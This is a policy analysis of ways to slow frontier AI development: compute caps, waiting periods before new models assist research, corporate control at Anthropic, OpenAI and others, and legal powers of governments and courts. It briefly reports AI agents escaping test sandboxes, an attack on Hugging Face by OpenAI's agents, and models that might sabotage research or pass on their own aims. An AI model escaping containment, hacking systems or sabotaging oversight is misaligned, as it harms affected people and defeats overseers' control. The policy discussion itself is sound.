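Whether a minimum for safety computing delays new capabilities depends on where the computing power comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who limits both how much service customers lose and how long any capability may be delayed. If the extra safety computing comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates, but risk could still fall a great deal. Where development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting a lot of computing power from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%. Where the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best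 rule Gan tested that also took computing power from capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

On this view, someone who opposes any slowdown could still support a safety minimum. But the percentages depend on how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk, companies should have incentives to move staff as well as computing power into safety or into new uses for existing AI.

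### Keeping the newest models out of research

A company can also keep training models without restriction but not use its best ones for its own research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing an AI to assist AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier. A stricter version, called a "freeze", bars any model above a fixed level of capability from research while the freeze is in effect.

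Amodei's proposed waiting period is shorter. Developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and full recursive self-improvement.

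Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

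A waiting period achieves more than a one-off delay to pretraining because it applies again to each new model. Three models in a row, each waiting 75 days, would hold up progress by 225 days if nothing useful happened during the waits. People and older models keep working, so the real delay is shorter. That delay grows as research comes to rely on the newest AI, which is why the later milestone slips further.

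Much depends on how "significantly" is defined. A company could release a series of modest upgrades, none of which counts as a significant advance, and rarely have to wait. It could also use a rival's new model, or release its own and have outsiders do the research for it. Lifland wants auditors to check for both. Someone must also decide which tasks count as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be valuable, but companies could mislabel restricted work to qualify for them.

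The nine-month version has some advantages over a cap. The public would probably get new models before those models began work on their successors, which would give society some warning. The rule would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to the next model. If AI turns out not to speed up research much, the rule would have little effect, so people who doubt the speedup would have less reason to object.

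elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research computing to be about as good as a rule on older models, or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, since the cap slows research immediately and the rule on older models has more effect later.

### Limiting total computing power

The strongest restriction sets an absolute limit on how much computing power exists, or on how much any company may use for research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that AI development relies on large amounts of computing power from a specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on research computing, a progressive tax on use below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. The cap would guard against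 dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax would address harms that build up as society struggles to adapt.

An absolute cap closes the gap in the 15% rule because buying more chips no longer entitles a company to more research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if growth in computing power halves, for example from quadrupling every year to doubling, growth in AI time horizons halves too. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, close to METR's 2025 estimate. This result assumes that better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments. It therefore rules out the scenario that worries many supporters of a slowdown, in which AI improves its own software at an ever faster rate on a fixed stock of chips.

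A limit on total chips is the most disruptive choice because it takes computing power from everyone, including hospitals, programmers and safety researchers. It also gives countries a reason to hide data centers. The AI Futures Project thinks a hasty international halt might require each country to temporarily switch off most of its AI chips, because there would be no time to set up subtler checks.

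### How far to trust the delay estimates

The same small group built the AI Futures Model, wrote the proposals and calculated their effects. No developer has been subject to any of these rules long enough to test the estimates. One of the most important inputs, how strongly research responds to computing power for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The results are sensitive to such inputs. In a modified version of the model, a lasting tenfold cut in research computing slows progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

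The basic equation also understates how much a halt to training slows progress. It multiplies all past training by today's software efficiency, which treats old training runs as if they had used algorithms discovered after they ended. Anthropic's six-week delay may therefore amount to somewhat more than two or three days of lost progress, as Lifland suspects, but far less than six weeks.

The choice between a cap and a waiting period depends on how much AI itself speeds up AI research, which is disputed. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power, and that AI's share falls below half once this extra computing power is counted separately. If so, limits on research computing should have more effect than usually assumed, and keeping new models out of the lab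 should have less. The AI Futures Project's ranking seems more reliable than its numerical estimates. Under almost any account of AI research, a rule covering the research itself works better than a short delay to one training run, but no one knows whether a 15% cap would delay progress by six months or two years.

### When to start and how long to hold on

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be good by the time AI has automated software engineering, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but all of them favor trying moderate ones. Most of the time gained from a constant cap comes early, when models are less dangerous but also less useful for safety research. But waiting is also risky, because the government may change its mind, or AI may pass the milestone before people agree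 that it has.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* concludes that nobody can time a fixed pause well, and prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate. A cap that began at 15% and rose by five points a quarter would take about two and a half years to return to 64%. Raising the cap gradually matters because progress may speed up when a limit ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if companies can then largely catch up to where they would have been.

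The AI Futures Project guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so limits in the United States alone could last a year at most if China keeps going. The group also believes that Washington could impose such limits today with little preparation. A reader of its blog replied that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. If it takes even half that long, measures that companies can adopt themselves, such as a waiting period, will matter most at first.

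### The options compared

| Restriction | What still advances | Easiest way around it | Estimated delay | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to large training runs | Algorithms, data, experiments, use of existing models | Save up improvements for the next run | 2 to 3 days for a six-week pretraining delay | A company needs time to fix security or safeguards before one particular model |
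| All computing power to customers | Cheaper running of existing models | Stockpile training data | Roughly the length of the halt | An emergency, while the government prepares better rules |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Research within the cap, which grows as companies buy chips | Mislabel research or use outside computers | About a year from January 2027 | The slowdown must start soon and auditors can see how companies use their chips |
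| Minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Research on the remaining 5%, plus side benefits of safety work | Buy training data from outside firms | No single figure | The aim is more safety research while companies keep earning |
| Only models at least nine months old may assist research | Training, and research by people and older models | Have outsiders do the research with new models | Small at first, larger as AI takes over research | AI is about to do most of the research |
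| 60 to 90 day waiting period | The same, with a shorter wait | Release many small upgrades | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 2 weeks for a 14-day wait | Companies want a first step that they can take voluntarily |
| Limit on total computing power | Better algorithms on existing chips | Hide data centers | Halving growth in computing power halves growth in time horizons | Several countries agree and can keep track of chips |

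## Who inside a company can stop development

At every frontier developer, the chief executive can delay a training run or keep a new model out of research. It is less clear who could stop a run that the chief executive wants to continue. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body with a public mission can choose most or all of the directors. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no such body.

### The chain of command at Anthropic

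Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Amodei, as chief executive, and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. The officer's duties include approving development decisions, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, so it is unclear whether the officer has a veto. Nothing in the policy protects the officer from dismissal. Anthropic has given the post to co-founders, first Sam McCandlish and from 2024 Jared Kaplan. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but may also find it harder to overrule a chief executive with whom he has spent years building the company.

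The board of directors can overrule both of them, since it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic filed to go public, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) worked out who held the company's seven board seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected a third director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its mission, filled the other four seats, but one had been empty since May, so the trust's directors had three of the six votes. Ties went to the chief executive unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote on halting a training run could therefore have split three to three and left the decision with Amodei, even though the trust was entitled to fill a majority of the seats.

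The board also has a safety and risk committee. In late October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

### What the trust can and cannot stop

The trust has up to five members, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four who held seats in October: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would probably have to judge the danger of a training run from Anthropic's briefings and any outside advice they sought.

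Accounts of the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under unpublished rules. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing to go public, the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, but its share carries no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing also explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes the trust's power as one to elect directors.

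The trust therefore cannot directly order a halt to a training run. It would have to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to order the halt or dismiss the chief executive. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes that this notice is meant to give the trust time to block those actions through its directors.

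Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust something closer to a veto in one case, when the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks rivals already impose. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. But the chief executive and the scaling officer approve the report first, so they have a lot of influence over whether it relies on that argument. The board also only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trust has appointed several directors, but it isn't known to have removed one or to have rejected a risk report.

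### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

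The founders cannot remove the trust's directors with this share alone, but they may still be able to end or overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. loops found no such provision in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's agreement, which was unpublished. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold a class of shares that lets them vote only on certain matters.

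The structure is therefore much better at protecting a halt the founders want than at forcing one they oppose. Investors who disliked a halt could not outvote the founders, but a trust that tried to force one might lose its power if the staff sided with the founders. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. As long as the founders stay, that judgment depends mostly on what they believe.

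### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove all the directors of the company that runs the business. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at that time, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it gains when the company's value rises.

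Under OpenAI's safety policy, as revised in April 2025, a group of staff advises on whether safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The attorneys general added two conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In 2025 the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's.

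This veto is stronger than the one Anthropic's trust has, but it applies to releases. An order halting releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The committee might be able to demand limits on training or internal testing as a safeguard, but the strongest measure the terms name is halting a release. The board is better placed to stop a training run outright, and the foundation has the power to replace the board. There is no well-known case of the committee blocking a release. OpenAI presented its 2026 pause in reinforcement learning as the company's own decision.

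The conditions could also change. One commentator told Fortune that OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would itself decide whether a project qualified and how close it was. Keeping the promise would end the race between the two projects, but it might not slow AI development, because OpenAI's staff and computers could speed up the other project.

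### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet and answers to Alphabet's board. Internal councils review the most serious risks, but Google appoints their members. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of Alphabet's shareholder votes, because their shares carry extra votes, so together they could probably decide a fight over who runs the company. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

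Meta and SpaceX are each controlled by one person. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls about 60% of its votes. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, and holds most of its votes. Either man could halt a training run on his own authority, and a director who tried to force him to halt one could soon lose their seat. xAI was also a public benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024.

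| Company | Who decides on a training run | Who could overrule or dismiss them | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The board, most of it elected by the trust | Regular risk reports with some redactions; findings of embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a staff safety group | The board, which the foundation appoints; the safety committee can halt releases | Safety reports on released models; incidents OpenAI discloses |
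| Google DeepMind | DeepMind and Google executives, with advice from internal councils | Pichai and Alphabet's board; ultimately Page and Brin | Safety reports on released models |
| Meta | Zuckerberg and the executives under him | In practice, nobody | Safety reports on some released models |
| SpaceX's AI division | Musk and the executives under him | In practice, nobody | Safety reports on some released models |

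### How much outsiders would learn

Anthropic promises more disclosure than most companies, but much of it comes after the decision. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has reported on, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These rules apply to models already in use, so a training run could start and finish without any announcement. Outsiders know about the delay to pretraining only because Amodei chose to announce it on November 30.

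At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full risk reports, so insiders see more than outsiders. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

Embedded evaluators would give outsiders a closer look. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that they would be much of a check, because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave them. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf adds that evaluators paid far less than the employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and he compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

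The objection is right that METR had no power to stop anything at Anthropic, but publicity matters more than the objection implies. METR published its estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up, and the board, the trust and governments could all act on that estimate. A company could refuse access next time if it expected to dislike the findings, so the arrangement is least dependable when outside scrutiny is most needed.

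### Investors, contracts and the law

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. They can therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and they cannot use their duty to shareholders as an excuse to continue development. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, but courts give them wide discretion, and they could often defend a halt as a way to avoid ruinous liability. Public benefit status does not oblige directors to stop, and in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests. Anthropic's announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, recognizes this limit. It presents the trust as a complement to the company's public benefit status, which lets directors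 consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

Even founders whom nobody can outvote face financial pressure not to stop development. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases for computing power and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so even the smaller figure equals more than six years of revenue at that rate. The company made these commitments expecting very rapid growth.

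How much these contracts discourage a pause depends on what Anthropic pauses. If it delays a training run, it can use the chips to serve customers and may even earn more for a while. If it withholds new models for a year while rivals release theirs, it could lose customers and still owe the payments. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. After telling investors that, the company would find it hard to justify stopping that work for long.

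The founders' wealth is at stake too. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $25.5 billion at the November 30 price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. A 10% fall in the price would cut each holding by about $2.6 billion, though four-fifths of that loss would reduce future donations.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay in training its latest AI model, 11 days after the company went public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is the only delay shareholders have seen, and it is weak evidence of how they would react to a real halt. Other news may have moved the price, and the delay will probably set Anthropic back very little. Investors might react very differently to a stop with no end date.

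### The power of staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Neither departure is known to have stopped a training run.

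Resignations can contribute to changes in how a company is run. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee. The board may have planned this anyway, and CEO Sam Altman initially sat on the committee even though it was supposed to oversee his decisions. Someone who resigns gives up their access to the company's models and their say in its internal debates.

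Staff acting together have had far more power, and in 2023 they used it to reverse a decision by the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. On November 17, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear legal authority, since the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote, but it gave staff and investors almost no explanation. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

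*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* draws a lesson from OpenAI's board crisis, that it is dangerous to assume power in an AI company matches what is on paper. Even with sound founding documents, a trust would find it hard to act against people with enormous incentives. But the crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board could halt development, because the directors removed a popular leader with little explanation and did not ask anyone to stop a particular training run. A board that showed staff clear evidence of danger might keep many more of them on its side, especially now that so many employees have asked for ways to slow down, but it would need to persuade them quickly. Anthropic's staff could use their votes to help the founders overrule the trust, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to reverse their board's decision.

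## What governments and courts can order

By early December 2026, no government had publicly ordered a frontier developer to stop training a model. Most of governments' legal powers over AI start to apply when a company releases or sells a model. Those powers could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model still in testing.

### Europe and China

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). These are formally requests, but a developer that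 ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious, well-supported cause for concern. It may also hold talks with the developer first, so the process would probably take months. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has not publicly ordered any company to withdraw a frontier model.

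Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over the tests in which the agents escaped. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. This is a good argument for the Commission's power over a model that later goes on the market, but a weaker one if the model never does. The exclusion also doesn't cover tests in "real-world conditions", but the Act defines these as planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape from a sandbox doesn't fit that definition well.

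The Act is also unclear about models used only inside a company. According to its preamble, the duties do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on its next model fits this description. The Commission's clearest power is therefore over sales in Europe, although few companies would want to give up their European customers to keep a training run going.

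China's rules leave a similar gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion, but they exempt research that the company does not offer to the public. But Chinese officials can stop a company in other ways. In November 2020, they halted the record share listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. They could probably stop a training run just as quickly, and outsiders might never hear about it.

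### What a president could do without Congress

No American statute was written to halt AI development, so a president would have to stretch laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Export controls are the fastest to use, because the Commerce Department can impose them on a single company by letter, without public consultation. Export law also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. In June 2026, a department order suddenly cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. A similar order could badly disrupt research at a company with many foreign employees, but it would not stop American staff from training a model in an American data center.

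The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president to block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The act is much better suited to keeping Chinese companies out of American data centers than to stopping an American company from using its own chips. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in February 2026, ruling that the act does not authorize tariffs.

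The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A president could conceivably assign a developer's chips to other work, which might stop both training and internal use within days. Nobody has tried this, and a court might not accept that reassigning the chips promotes national defense. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the government's terms, rather than to halt development.

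A president who ordered a halt without Congress's approval would face a Supreme Court precedent from 1952. That year, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Court struck down the seizure within eight weeks because Congress had not authorized it. Today's Court also requires clear permission from Congress before the executive decides questions of vast economic importance. An unlawful order might still delay a training run for a few weeks, unless a judge suspended it sooner.

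The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has made companies destroy models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A similar order could cover a model in internal use, but the FTC would need evidence of deception or substantial harm to consumers. That evidence would be hard to find in a training run that nobody outside the company has seen. In October the commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

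### The White House accord and Congress

The Trump administration has mostly asked companies to restrain themselves. Its June executive order on advanced AI set up voluntary checks of models before release. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI).

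*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

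The accord covers training, which most existing law does not, but nobody can use it to stop a training run because it creates no legal duties and includes no penalties. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord could still be useful, because a board committee that receives an alarming audit would find it harder to claim ignorance later. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

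Congress has not passed any law of this kind, though its members have proposed very different approaches. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing program before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passed national safeguards. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in existing data centers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

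Bills that have not passed by January 3 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both houses. Senate Democrats say they are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Steven Cohen of Columbia University predicts that the administration will veto anything Congress passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Even a bill with broad support would take months to pass, and the agency enforcing it would then need to hire staff and write rules.

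### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The law gives the state some information about unreleased models but no power to stop their training, use or release.

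SB 53 gives some legal force to a company's own promises. A developer breaks the law if its framework requires it to halt at a certain threshold and it continues anyway. But the developer can weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only with changes that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law. An earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

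### Amodei's principles for a federal law

The legislation that Amodei outlined on November 30 would fill most of these gaps. Under its first principle, companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators. The second principle would require that government agencies, or organizations they license, test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could then block a release, an internal deployment or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

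The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, and the fourth is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, possibly a waiting period. The fifth would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei earlier considered capping the computing power used for capabilities research, but now prefers to have an agency block models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules.

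Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train". That is a big change from five months earlier, in June, when Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and asked for a power to block or reverse their release, without mentioning training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on AI capabilities that would rise only as safeguards were shown to work, but they did not say who would enforce the limits.

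Much would depend on whether companies may train while the agency is deciding. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. If companies may train until the agency objects, a careful process could easily last longer than the training run. If they need approval before they start, every delay at the agency becomes a pause, whether or not the model is dangerous. Amodei's phrase "ability to block" fits either system. Requiring approval first would be much more effective at preventing harm during training, but it would give officials far more power over companies they dislike.

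### Asking a judge for a halt

Courts can in principle order a company to stop training, and several plaintiffs have asked them to. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. On September 28, he asked a county circuit court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the motion, he cites the Hugging Face breach and other attacks by OpenAI's agents, and argues that OpenAI has itself endorsed a slowdown, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

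The judge had not ruled by mid-November. In response to the motion, OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The pause makes an order less urgent, but an order would stop OpenAI from changing its mind. In October eight more states sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

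On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a broader suit, asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. Their case is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows judges to forbid unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, the development of superintelligence and the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or property of the community at large.

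The plaintiffs quote company leaders heavily, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They argue that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, in a passage of the complaint quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The leaders' warnings help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous enough to ban.

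The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits could well meet this requirement.

A judge seems less likely to grant the full halt. No statute bans recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, so those claims depend on general ideas of unfairness and nuisance. The claim about hacking is stronger because breaking into computers is already illegal. A judge would also have to define frontier development and supervise five companies, and California courts can decline cases that require them to settle complicated questions of economic policy. A narrower order, such as one barring companies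 from testing agents with a route to the internet, seems more likely. A temporary order could come within weeks or months, while a full trial and appeals could take years.

The companies could also be sued for slowing down together. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to do so.

### The request to pause cryptography research

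In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government.

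The reported request targets one line of research and would not affect training or other uses of the models. The NSA has no general power to order such a pause at a private company. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls, and a law that lets them impose secrecy on inventions applies to patent applications. In 1978 they used that law to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but they withdrew it after protests. The NSA later asked researchers to submit papers for voluntary review before publication.

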